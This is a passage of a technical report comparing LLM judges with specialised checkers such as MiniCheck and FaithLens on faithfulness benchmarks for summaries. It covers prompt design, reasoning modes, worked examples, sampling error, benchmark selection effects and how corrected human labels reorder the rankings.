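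### What the judge returns

A yes-or-no verdict matches the definition of faithfulness and is easy to count. Seo and colleagues asked for three labels, with a separate one for contradictions. The extra label helps editors, who will usually want to see contradictions first.

Graded answers need a carefully chosen pass mark. The judge prompt in *Play Favorites* (2025) has a five-step scale from "none is faithful" to "all is faithful", and only the top step meets the strict rule. A summary rated "mostly" faithful contains an error, so counting the top two steps as a pass loosens the standard.

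Another problem with a rating from 1 to 5 is that it mixes how many errors there are with how serious they seem. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) added one kind of error at a time to news summaries and had Themis and Prometheus, two open models trained specifically to rate text, rate the versions with and without errors. Themis typically gave a 2 to summaries with swapped names or reversed meanings, but a 3 to those with wrong numbers or dates, the same as for spelling mistakes. Prometheus gave a 1 for swapped names and reversed meanings and a 4 for most other kinds of error. A user who accepts every summary rated 4 or higher could therefore accept plain factual mistakes. These results probably understate the problem, since Vasava and Jiang analysed only pairs in which the error had changed the rating.

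The single number can also hide doubt. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the printed rating is just the one it picked. Vasava and Jiang used these probabilities to compute an expected rating,

E = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + 3·P(3) + 4·P(4) + 5·P(5),

after rescaling the five probabilities so that they add up to 1. If a judge gives the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25, it will most often print 4, but the expected rating is 3.7. Another summary might also get a 4 with an expected rating of 4.4, and the printed numbers would not distinguish them.

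The same method turns a yes-or-no judge into one that gives scores:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

With P(yes) = 0.56 and P(no) = 0.14, the score is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.14) = 0.80. The user can then choose a threshold, as with a specialised checker. However, some commercial services don't return token probabilities, and if the judge writes out its reasoning first, the score tends to be close to 0 or 1 because the reasoning has usually settled the answer. An alternative is to run the judge several times and count the yes answers, which costs several times as much.

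The most useful output for a human reviewer is a quotation from the source with a short reason. A simple program can check that the quoted words occur in the source. Si and colleagues found that asking for an explanation before the verdict changed the average score by one point or less for 10 of the 11 judges. The exception was the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2, which dropped from 84.4 to 82.2.

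A judge can give a convincing reason for a wrong verdict. Seo and colleagues collected 344 verdicts that disagreed with the human label but whose reasoning had passed three automatic quality checks by another language model. People who read them found the judge clearly wrong in 68 of the 344.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Some judges also have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. In tests by Si and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 84.4 in macro F1 in this mode and 76.8 in its ordinary mode.

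The prompt told the judge to think step by step in both modes, so the 7.6-point gap measures what a mode trained for reasoning adds to ordinary written-out steps. The gap narrowed to 5.7 points (82.2 against 76.5) when the prompt also asked for an explanation.

Most of the difference came from certain datasets. The score rose from 65.5 to 83.5 on summaries of interviews and from 75.5 to 86.8 on CNN news summaries, but stayed at 88 on a set of fact-checked answers to search queries. Each of these sets has fewer than 100 claims, which is too few to conclude that summaries need reasoning most. Just asking for an explanation lowered the ordinary mode's score on the CNN set from 75.5 to 63.4, so results for single datasets are very noisy.

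Seo and colleagues found smaller gains when they compared two open models with versions further trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model. The score of Llama 3.3 70B rose from 78.1 to 81.7, and that of Qwen 2.5 32B rose from 81.2 to 82.9.

The results for trained checkers are mixed. ClearCheck does equally well with and without written reasoning. But an early version of FaithLens scored 75.8 when Si and colleagues trained it to write only a short explanation before its verdict, compared with 82.6 when it reasoned at length first. For a judge that has a reasoning mode, the evidence favours turning it on, at least when the prompt contains no examples.

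### Worked examples in the prompt

A few-shot prompt gives the judge some example claims with the correct answers before the claim it has to decide. The examples can show how to judge borderline cases, which are hard to cover with rules.

Seo and colleagues wrote nine examples, three for each of their labels. They drew the claims from ANLI and from their own synthetic multi-hop data, so none came from the test documents. Large language models drafted a line of reasoning for each example, and the researchers checked and corrected it. All the judges got the same nine. Macro F1 on ClearFacts rose for 11 of the 12 judges, including these:

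| Judge | No examples | Nine examples | Range with four other sets of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.4 | 88.7 | – |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 | 86.4 to 87.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0 | 86.0 | 85.3 to 85.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81.2 | 83.9 | 83.5 to 84.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 73.9 | 73.4 to 75.1 |

The last column suggests that any reasonable set of examples works about equally well. It also raises doubt about whether the examples caused the gain, since the two prompts differ in their instructions too. The prompt without examples is lenient and accepts a claim that the document strongly implies, while the prompt with examples is strict about missing information.

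The judges became stricter with the second prompt. Seo and colleagues also ran both prompts on GrayFacts, the ambiguous claims they had set aside. When the language was ambiguous, GPT-4o accepted 83% of claims with the first prompt and 57% with the second. Stricter wording alone might have produced part of the improvement, but nobody tested the strict instructions without examples. That version is easy to try before adding examples.

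The examples lowered some scores. On CoverBench, which includes tables and other complex formats, o1 fell from 81.9 to 78.5 and o3-mini from 84.1 to 80.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had one of the highest scores without examples, appears to be the one judge that didn't improve overall. It lost 2 points on the LLM-AggreFact claims and about 8 on scientific ones.

Examples may also provide some of the same benefit as reasoning. On the LLM-AggreFact claims, adding examples reduced the reasoning version's lead over the ordinary version from 4.0 points to 1.1 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 2.5 to 1.9 for Qwen 2.5 32B.

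Si and colleagues reused these examples and reported larger gains, from 76.1 to 82.5 for GPT-4o and from 76.8 to 85.1 for o1. These gains are probably too big. On HoVer, one of the 12 datasets, their scores with examples are identical to those Seo and colleagues got after correcting the labels, while their scores without examples are close to those from before the correction. If the two sets of labels got mixed, part of the rise comes from cleaner labels. Five points is the safer estimate, since GPT-4o rises from 83.3 to 88.3 when the results of Seo and colleagues are averaged over the same 12 datasets, all with corrected labels.

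Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, is the newest judge in either experiment and the one that didn't benefit from examples in the prompt. Someone using a current model should therefore test it with and without examples on a few hundred labelled claims before paying for the longer prompt.

### Examples from the same article

Tamber and colleagues took the idea much further with FaithJudge. They gave the judge annotated summaries of the same article it was working on, instead of general examples. In these summaries, human annotators had marked each faulty passage, pointed to the relevant part of the article and noted how serious the problem was.

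The test used FaithBench, the set of hard cases described earlier, which has ten labelled summaries for each of 75 articles. To judge one summary, the prompt included the other nine with their notes. With o3-mini at high reasoning effort as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%, while the same model had reached at most 68.8% without the notes. GPT-4o reached 79.5% with them, but Llama 3.1 8B reached only 60.8%, so the extra material does little to help a weak judge.

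The 84% covers only summaries that annotators considered either fully consistent or plainly wrong. The judge accepted 176 of the 203 consistent ones and rejected 322 of the 396 wrong ones. Tamber and colleagues left out 84 summaries whose worst fault was adding true information that the article doesn't contain, along with 67 questionable ones. The 84 summaries with added information are also unfaithful under the strict definition, and the judge accepted 50 of them. In a separate test that counted all of these as unfaithful, balanced accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 65.2% for a prompt without notes.

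As Tamber and colleagues added more annotated summaries to the prompt as examples, the judge caught a clearly larger share of the unfaithful summaries but accepted a slightly smaller share of the faithful ones. They call these shares sensitivity and specificity; this report calls them the true negative rate and the true positive rate. Even with all nine examples, the judge missed about one unfaithful summary in five.

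The method works because different models tend to make errors on the same passages, so a note about one summary often applies to another summary of the same article. This explanation is inferred from the design, and the experiment didn't test it directly. Because the notes concern particular passages, they are of no use for a different article. To check a summary of a new article, people would first have to annotate several other summaries of it, and it would be quicker for them to check the one summary themselves.

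FaithJudge makes sense when the articles stay the same and the summarisers change. Tamber and colleagues built it for a leaderboard where each new model summarises the same articles, so the human work can be reused for every model. A company that compares summarisers on its own fixed test set could do the same.

General examples are the realistic option for new articles, and using them instead of notes on the same article may lose less accuracy than the FaithBench results suggest. On RAGTruth, another labelled dataset with more ordinary summaries, notes on the same article raised balanced accuracy from 80.3% to 84.9%. GPT-4o gained about as much from nine examples unrelated to the articles it was checking, although the two experiments used different judges, data and measures.

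## Which is more accurate on shared benchmarks

The best specialised checkers have been roughly as accurate as the best LLM judges of the same year when the judges' prompts included no worked examples. With examples, large judges have been more accurate than checkers, though nearly all the evidence for this comes from one set of experiments. Checkers are clearly more accurate than judges of about the same size.

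Most of these comparisons use LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark that Tang and colleagues built to test MiniCheck, or a cleaned sample of it.

### What LLM-AggreFact contains

The first version combined ten datasets in which people had labelled whether a document supported each claim. Its test set has about 13,000 claims. A later version added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth.

| Dataset | Claims to check |
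|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN and AggreFact-XSum | News summaries by older models trained only to summarise |
| TofuEval-MediaSum and TofuEval-MeetingBank | Sentences from summaries of interviews and council meetings, written by six LLMs |
| ClaimVerify | Sentences from the answers of four AI search engines |
| LFQA | Sentences from long answers based on retrieved documents |
| ExpertQA | Sentences from answers to questions by experts in 32 fields |
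| Reveal | Steps of model-written reasoning |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from LLM answers to search queries |
| WiCE | Sentences from Wikipedia, checked against the pages they cite |
| RAGTruth (added later) | LLM responses based on supplied documents, including summaries |

Tang and colleagues excluded datasets with artificially inserted errors, so the remaining errors are ones that models or Wikipedia editors actually made. They compute balanced accuracy for each dataset and then average the scores, so small and large datasets count equally.

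Only four of the ten original datasets consist of summaries, so it helps to look at those four separately when checking summaries. Even these are dated, because newer models make fewer and subtler errors. The news summaries come from models such as BART and PEGASUS, which predate ChatGPT, and the six LLMs behind the TofuEval summaries include GPT-3.5 and Vicuna.

The studies below do not publish an average for summaries alone, so this report calculates the summary columns in the next three tables as plain means of the published scores for the four summary datasets.

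### GPT-4 and the first MiniCheck

In 2024, *MiniCheck* compared eight LLM judges with its new checkers and with older ones. All the judges got the same prompt with no examples, and most of the checkers used a threshold of 0.5. The scores are balanced accuracy.

| Model | Kind | All ten datasets | Four summary datasets | Six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Judge | 75.3 | 73.6 | 76.3 |
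| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | Checker | 74.7 | 73.8 | 75.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Judge | 74.1 | 73.5 | 74.6 |
| Mistral Large | Judge | 73.4 | 70.2 | 75.6 |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa | Checker | 72.7 | 70.6 | 74.8 |
| AlignScore | Checker | 70.4 | 66.4 | 73.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Judge | 69.6 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| SummaC (version without extra training) | Checker | 67.9 | 63.3 | 71.0 |
| QAFactEval | Checker | 66.5 | 60.9 | 70.3 |

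MiniCheck with 770 million parameters came within a point of GPT-4 overall and matched it on summaries. AlignScore, the best of the older checkers, scored closer to GPT-3.5.

GPT-4 and MiniCheck nearly tied overall, but they differed more on some datasets. MiniCheck was 7.0 points ahead on answers from search engines, but 8.2 behind on Wikipedia sentences and 5.2 behind on the single facts in FactCheck-GPT. The gaps were smaller on summaries, where MiniCheck led by 3.2 points on CNN and 2.2 on interviews, and GPT-4 led by 2.2 on XSum and 2.6 on meetings.

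AlignScore's weak result on summaries is due in large part to the CNN dataset, where it scored 52.4, barely better than guessing. On the other three summary datasets, it averaged 71.1 and GPT-4 averaged 75.9, a gap of 4.8 points compared with 7 in the table.

Tang and colleagues also checked whether differences in score could be due to chance. They resampled the claims 1,000 times and recomputed the scores to see how often the leading model stayed ahead. They did this for each dataset separately but not for the average, so the test does not show whether the 0.6-point difference in average score between GPT-4 and MiniCheck could be due to chance.

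Later in 2024, the MiniCheck team opened a public ranking, described in *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. It added RAGTruth and newer models, and again used prompts without examples. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, the larger checker from Bespoke Labs, ranked first, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2, which had overtaken the newest versions of GPT-4. The checker has 7 billion parameters and beat much larger judges, but the ranking tested those judges only with prompts that contained no examples.

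### Judges with worked examples

In 2025, Seo and colleagues tested 12 LLM judges and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on ClearFacts, which has 1,590 claims from 14 datasets, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact. They had corrected some of the labels and removed ambiguous claims. They ran each judge once without examples in the prompt and once with nine. The scores are macro F1.

| Model | Examples in prompt | All 14 datasets | Eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets | Four summary datasets |
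|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Nine | 88.7 | 90.9 | 87.8 |
| GPT-4o | Nine | 87.3 | 89.5 | 85.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 86.0 | 88.1 | 83.8 |
| o1 | None | 85.4 | 85.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4o | None | 83.3 | 85.0 | 79.4 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | None | 81.2 | 86.7 | 79.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 67.2 | 63.7 | 56.5 |

The best judge leads MiniCheck by 7.5 points in the first column of scores and by 4.2 points on the eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets. The larger figure overstates the difference for ordinary claims because MiniCheck does badly on the added datasets, which involve tables or combining several articles.

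On those eleven datasets, whether MiniCheck or an LLM judge is more accurate depends largely on whether the judge's prompt includes examples. Without examples, MiniCheck beats 10 of the 12 judges and loses only to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. With examples, 8 of the 12 judges beat it, including Llama 3.3 70B by a tenth of a point. The earlier claim that a small checker could outperform the leading judges was therefore correct for the prompts in use, but it did not reflect the best those judges could do.

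The summary datasets show the same pattern with a wider gap. MiniCheck and o1 both score about 80 when o1 is given no examples, and o1 scores almost 8 points higher than MiniCheck when it is given them. Part of that gain may come from the stricter wording of the second prompt, but either way the user gets it by changing a prompt.

The corrected labels may slightly favour GPT-4o, because it was one of four models whose disagreements with the original labels determined which labels people reviewed. Neither o1 nor Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the four.

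ClearCheck scores 87.1 on the eleven datasets, slightly better than MiniCheck but still below the best judges.

### FaithLens and GPT-5.2

In December 2025, Si and colleagues compared their checker FaithLens with newer judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the same month. They used twelve of the datasets in ClearFacts, namely HoVer and the eleven from LLM-AggreFact. The judges were given no examples in this comparison. FaithLens came first with a macro F1 of 86.4, just ahead of GPT-5.2 with 86.1.

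Some of the other published scores are probably too low. Si and colleagues ran FaithLens, AlignScore, FactCG and the newest judges themselves, but copied the scores for models that Seo and colleagues had already tested. The copied scores seem to come from an older version of Seo and colleagues' results, since the HoVer scores are closer to those for the uncorrected labels.

The table therefore gives two sets of scores where possible. The recalculated scores are averages of Seo and colleagues' corrected results over the same datasets.

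| Model | Kind | Twelve datasets, as published | Twelve datasets, recalculated | Four summary datasets, as published | Four summary datasets, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | Checker | 86.4 | – | 84.1 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | Judge | 86.1 | – | 81.5 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning mode | Judge | 84.4 | – | 84.6 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | Judge | 83.0 | – | 77.5 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Judge | 82.6 | 86.9 | 79.7 | 83.8 |
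| o3 | Judge | 82.1 | – | 77.9 | – |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | Checker | 80.7 | 85.1 | 73.7 | 79.9 |
| FactCG | Checker | 78.2 | – | 74.0 | – |
| o1 | Judge | 76.8 | 84.5 | 71.7 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 76.1 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 79.4 |
| AlignScore | Checker | 75.6 | – | 66.5 | – |

The recalculated scores change the results for older models considerably. FaithLens's lead over MiniCheck falls from 5.7 points to 1.3 on the twelve datasets, and from about 10 to about 4 on summaries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ten months older than GPT-5.2, moves slightly ahead of FaithLens on the twelve datasets. GPT-4o also passes FaithLens, averaging 88.3, when given the nine examples.

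These comparisons assume that Si and colleagues tested FaithLens on the same corrected labels. They describe their test data as the cleaned version, but the mismatch in the copied scores leaves some doubt. Their comparison of FaithLens with GPT-5.2 and the other models they ran themselves is safer, since any fault in the labels would affect every model.

Among those models, FaithLens does as well as the best judges and is probably much smaller. It also does about as well as its teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode. The two are half a point apart on summaries, and FaithLens is 2 points ahead across all twelve datasets.

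GPT-5.2 drops to third place on summaries. It scores highest of any model on CNN summaries (87.9) but is 6 points behind FaithLens on XSum and 7 behind on meetings. Si and colleagues did not test it with the nine examples.

The 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable, because the 2024 study used balanced accuracy on the original labels and the 2025 studies used macro F1 on a selected and corrected sample. AlignScore's similar averages on summaries, 66.4 in 2024 and 66.5 in 2025, are a coincidence. "MiniCheck" also refers to a 770-million-parameter model in 2024 and a 7-billion-parameter model in 2025.

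### How large a lead has to be

A checker's score depends partly on which claims happened to be in the test. The usual measure of this is the standard error, which for a share *p* measured on *n* claims is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The twelve datasets contain 1,264 claims, so a score of 86% has a standard error of √(0.86 × 0.14/1,264), or about 1 point. The four summary datasets contain only 350 claims, and a score of 84% there has a standard error of about 2 points. The true value usually lies within two standard errors, which means 2 points either way for the full test and 4 for the summaries. A single dataset of about 90 claims has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so its score could easily be off by 7 or 8. (The formula is for plain accuracy, but it is a good guide to macro F1 when the labels are fairly balanced, as they are here.)

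When two models are tested on the same claims, any gap in their accuracy comes from the claims on which their verdicts differ. Seo and colleagues found that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on 85.3% of ClearFacts, so they differed on 14.7%. If other pairs differ about as often, the standard error of the gap is roughly √(0.147/1,264), or 1.1 points, on the full test and √(0.147/350), or 2.0 points, on summaries. A lead is therefore reliable only if it exceeds about 2 points on the full test or 4 points on summaries.

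By that standard, FaithLens and GPT-5.2 are tied, with a gap of 0.3 points on the full test and 2.6 on summaries. DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode is tied with them. FaithLens's leads over GPT-4.1, o3, FactCG and AlignScore are too large to be due to chance, and so is the lead of o1 with examples over MiniCheck. FaithLens's recalculated 4-point lead over MiniCheck on summaries is borderline.

Sampling error does not account for wrong labels or for the possibility that a judge will give different verdicts when run again.

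### A comparison on summaries alone

Tamber and colleagues tested checkers and judges only on summaries, with the original labels. Three of their four datasets are ordinary collections of summaries: AggreFact (with CNN and XSum pooled), the summaries in RAGTruth, and the meeting summaries in TofuEval. The fourth, FaithBench, is deliberately hard and needs to be considered separately.

Each model was tested on both whole summaries and separate claims. For whole summaries, the judges' prompts asked for either a structured JSON answer or step-by-step reasoning, and included no worked examples. The table shows balanced accuracy, with the three ordinary datasets averaged.

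| Model | What it checks | Three ordinary datasets | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Whole summary, step-by-step prompt | 82.4 | 62.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Whole summary, step-by-step prompt | 81.0 | 58.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Whole summary, step-by-step prompt | 80.5 | 63.3 |
| GPT-4o | Whole summary, JSON prompt | 80.2 | 65.9 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | Whole summary | 79.4 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Whole summary, step-by-step prompt | 78.0 | 58.8 |
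| o3-mini, high effort | Whole summary, JSON prompt | 77.0 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Whole summary, JSON prompt | 77.0 | 66.6 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | Separate claims | 74.8 | 60.1 |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa | Separate claims | 71.3 | 61.6 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Separate claims | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| AlignScore, large | Separate claims | 66.0 | 62.8 |

On the ordinary datasets, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scores 3 points below the best judge and above Llama 3.3 70B, a model ten times its size. It beats o3-mini with the prompt that gives o3-mini 77.0, but not with the one that gives it 80.5. Scores differ as much between prompts here as they do between good judges and the best checker.

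The older checkers are much weaker. AlignScore is 16 points behind GPT-4o, and the RoBERTa version of MiniCheck is 11 behind. Both do better on separate claims than on whole summaries, as small judges do. Across all four datasets, AlignScore falls from 65.2 on separate claims to 58.3 on whole summaries, and the RoBERTa MiniCheck falls from 68.8 to 62.5. Comparing a small checker with a large judge on whole summaries therefore gives the judge an advantage. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B is an exception, rising from 71.2 on separate claims to 73.5 on whole summaries.

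HHEM-2.1-Open is a checker made by Vectara, where several members of the research team work. It does well for a model with only 110 million parameters, but its training data included the training split of RAGTruth, one of the three ordinary datasets.

### Why scores near 50% on FaithBench are misleading

Bao and colleagues built FaithBench from summaries by ten LLMs from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every checker they tested had a balanced accuracy between 45% and 58%. Taken alone, these results suggest that automatic checking doesn't work on summaries by modern models.

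The choice of summaries explains much of the result. To focus their annotators on difficult cases, the researchers ran five detectors over a large collection of summaries: the checkers HHEM-2.1-Open, True-NLI and TrueTeacher, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as judges. They kept source passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries, then removed passages that were noisy or needed special knowledge. This left 66 passages and 660 summaries.

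Suppose two checkers each judge 85% of summaries correctly and make their mistakes independently. They disagree on 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5% of summaries, and exactly one of them is right each time. On a test made only of those summaries, their accuracies add up to 100%, so each scores 50%. Two checkers that are right 95% of the time would also score 50% each, because the test leaves out every summary that both get right.

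With five detectors and the looser rule of seven summaries in ten, the arithmetic limits accuracy less strictly, but in the same direction. This limit doesn't apply to checkers that took no part in the selection, such as MiniCheck, but they are still tested without most of the easy cases. Accuracy on FaithBench therefore shows how a checker does on disputed summaries, and Bao and colleagues warn that neither the scores nor the rankings carry over to summaries in general.

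The selection can also reverse a ranking, because it lowers the scores of the detectors used to make it. The two judges used for the selection had the step-by-step prompt. In the table above, that prompt scores higher than the JSON prompt on the ordinary datasets for GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, but 3 to 8 points lower on FaithBench for all three. Similarly, HHEM-2.1-Open scores higher on whole summaries than on separate claims in the ordinary datasets (70.1 against 67.3), but lower on FaithBench (52.6 against 66.7). Tamber and colleagues mark the affected scores for this reason.

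Scores also depend on how a study treats disputed labels. Bao and colleagues counted summaries with questionable content as unfaithful and those with harmless additions as faithful. Tamber and colleagues left both groups out. GPT-4o with the step-by-step prompt scores 56.3 under the first rule and 62.5 under the second, while the RoBERTa version of MiniCheck scores 55.0 under both. GPT-4o's lead grows from about 1 point to more than 7, although the two studies also differ slightly in their passages and in how they combined the annotators' opinions.

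FaithBench is still useful for choosing a model to decide the cases left over once a cheap checker has handled the obvious ones, because its disputed summaries resemble those cases. The judges do better than MiniCheck on these summaries. With the JSON prompt, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B score between 66 and 69, while no version of MiniCheck in the table reaches 62.

### Who ran the tests

Developers of checkers produced most of these results. Tang and colleagues tested their own MiniCheck, the leaderboard's organisers developed the method behind its top entry, and Si and colleagues tested their own FaithLens. In each case the new checker finished first or close to the leading judge. Seo and colleagues also presented a checker, but their main finding favoured judges. Tamber and colleagues ranked their employer's HHEM below both GPT-4o and MiniCheck on average.

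Such a comparison can favour the developers' own system without any dishonesty, because they spend months adjusting it and then run the others with default settings. The defaults in the FaithLens study put both LLM judges and specialised checkers at a disadvantage, since the judges were given no examples and AlignScore had a fixed threshold of 0.5.

The threshold seems to have greatly lowered AlignScore's macro F1 on CNN summaries, which was 45.7. The corrected CNN set has 62 supported and 21 unsupported claims. A program that accepts all of them gets an F1 of 124/(124 + 21) = 0.855 for "supported" and 0 for "unsupported", which average to a macro F1 of 42.8. AlignScore scored only slightly higher, so it probably accepted nearly every claim. It might have caught more errors with a higher threshold, so 45.7 is a poor measure of what the model can do.

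The same caution applies to judges, since the newest one in any of these tables, GPT-5.2, is now a year old. The results show that a well-trained checker with 8 billion parameters could match the leading judges of late 2025 without examples, on claims mostly written by models from 2024 or earlier. They don't show how it compares with judges available at the end of 2026.

### Judges and checkers of the same size

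Users who can't send documents to an outside company, or can't afford a large model, have to choose between a small judge and a small checker. The evidence on that choice is much more one-sided.

Si and colleagues applied their training method to two small Qwen models as well as to Llama. With only a prompt, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 73.9 on the twelve datasets, and after training it scored 84.9. The 3B version rose from 73.3 to 83.4. In tests by Seo and colleagues, worked examples greatly improved Llama 3.1 8B, but it still scored only 76.1 on the LLM-AggreFact datasets, more than 10 points below MiniCheck. Tamber and colleagues also found that the specialised checker was more accurate on summaries. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B averaged 73.5 over their four datasets, while the best results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B were 67.8 and 65.7.

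*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, August 2026) extends this to models that fit on an ordinary gaming graphics card. Its system, HallDetect, uses a small LLM only to split a response into claims, then checks the claims with DeBERTa, an entailment model with 435 million parameters.

HallDetect cuts the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which gives up to 31 overlapping views of it, from the whole document down to short passages. For each claim *c* it computes

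score(*c*) = highest probability of support in any piece − highest probability of contradiction in any piece.

The two highest values may come from different pieces. If any claim scores 0 or less, HallDetect flags the whole response. Otherwise, it flags the response if the geometric mean of all the claim scores is below 0.5.

This rule is stricter about contradictions than about unsupported additions, which are easier to miss in a long summary than in a short one. A claim that the source never mentions gets low probabilities for both support and contradiction, so its score is close to 0 and may be slightly positive. If that score is 0.01 and the summary has two other claims scoring 0.9 and 0.8, the result is (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.01)^(1/3) = 0.19, and HallDetect flags the summary. If the summary instead has nine other claims scoring 0.95 each, the result is (0.95⁹ × 0.01)^(1/10) = 0.60, and the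 summary passes.

Oukelmoun and colleagues compared HallDetect with judges based on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, and with other lightweight methods. They compressed all the LLMs to 4 bits per parameter, which saves memory but can make answers less reliable. The four benchmarks covered news summaries, dialogue summaries, summaries with deliberately inserted errors, and answers to biomedical questions. HallDetect did best on three of the four, and its results varied less than the judges' when the researchers changed the LLM.

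HallDetect probably has that stability because its LLM only has to copy out claims from a short response, whereas a judge has to read the whole source and reason about it, which compression impairs more. The result is good evidence against using a compressed small judge, but it doesn't apply to large judges, which Oukelmoun and colleagues did not test. It also doesn't show whether HallDetect is better than an existing small checker. They plan to compare it with MiniCheck next.

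## How errors in the human labels change the ranking

All the scores so far count a checker as wrong when it disagrees with the human label, even if the label itself is wrong. Label errors therefore raise the scores of checkers that are strict or lenient in the same places as the annotators, and lower the scores of checkers that correctly disagree with them. When Seo and colleagues corrected the labels in their sample to make ClearFacts, the specialised checker they tested fell behind several LLM judges.

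### From 1,749 claims to ClearFacts

The sample began with 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, split almost evenly between supported and unsupported. Seo and colleagues didn't reread them all. They used language models to find the labels most likely to be wrong:

1. Four LLM judges (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) checked every claim and gave their reasoning. On about 40% of the claims, at least one of them disagreed with the human label.
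2. GPT-4o-mini graded the reasoning with three separate prompts. They asked whether it covered the whole claim, whether it led logically to the verdict, and whether each step was sound. In 344 cases the reasoning passed all three.
3. Five of the paper's authors inspected these cases, two to a case. They answered whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

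| Finding | Claims | Share of the 344 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human label was wrong | 117 | 34% | Kept with a corrected label |
| The claim was ambiguous | 159 | 46% | Moved to GrayFacts |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 20% | Kept with the original label |

ClearFacts consists of the 1,590 claims outside GrayFacts. In the original sample, 6.7% of claims had wrong labels and 9.1% were ambiguous. Seo and colleagues warn against applying these rates to the full datasets, because they had already filtered out unclear claims and balanced the labels.

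The two readers of a case initially gave matching answers only 52.4% of the time. In 106 cases they disagreed about whether the reasoning was correct, although neither had marked anything as debatable. They reviewed those cases again to separate mistakes from ambiguity. Agreement was low partly because these were the hardest cases in the sample, but it also means that many of the "corrected" labels are one defensible reading among several.

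### What makes a claim ambiguous

Seo and colleagues sorted the 159 ambiguous claims by the main source of doubt.

| Type | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 60 | The claim gives a person's full name, but the source doesn't |
| Linguistic | 47 | A company says its tweet "was a joke, and no offense was meant", and the summary says it apologised |
| Knowledge | 32 | The reader has to know that H₂O is water |
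| Numerical | 16 | The source has 1000.3 and the claim has 1000 |
| Other | 4 | – |

One claim from the CNN summaries depends on two names for a football club, "United" and "Red Devils". An LLM judge took both to mean Manchester United and accepted the claim. That is reasonable, but a human annotator who didn't know the nickname might have rejected it. Seo and colleagues classified this case under knowledge and later noticed that it was also contextually ambiguous.

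### The new ranking

The table compares the macro F1 scores of nine systems before and after the cleaning. None of the judges had examples in the prompt.

| Model | Original labels | Rank | ClearFacts | Rank | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 | 26.7 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 | 9.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, reasoning version | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 | 8.7 |
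| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning version | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 | 11.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68.9 | 6 | 81.2 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 | 7 | 79.5 | 7 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 | 8 | 78.1 | 8 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 9 | 67.2 | 9 | 13.5 |

MiniCheck's fall from second to fifth exaggerates its decline. A gap on this many claims has to exceed about 2 points to be reliable, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 lead MiniCheck by that much on ClearFacts. Still, MiniCheck went from 0.7 points ahead of o1 on the original labels to 4.2 points behind on the cleaned ones, which is a large change.

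The cleaning mostly affected claims that people had labelled unsupported. The published counts and scores imply that 79 of the 117 corrections turned "unsupported" into "supported", and that 139 of the 159 ambiguous claims had been labelled unsupported. Altogether, the cleaning changed or removed a quarter of the original "unsupported" labels, compared with 7% of the "supported" ones. This helps lenient checkers, which had been losing points for accepting those claims.

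MiniCheck is stricter than o1 on GrayFacts, accepting 56% of the claims while o1 accepts 86%. Excluding GrayFacts therefore removed about 144 apparent errors for o1 but only 99 for MiniCheck. This difference accounts for at least half of the change in the gap between them, and the corrected labels account for the rest.

### Why the weakest judge beats o1 on GrayFacts

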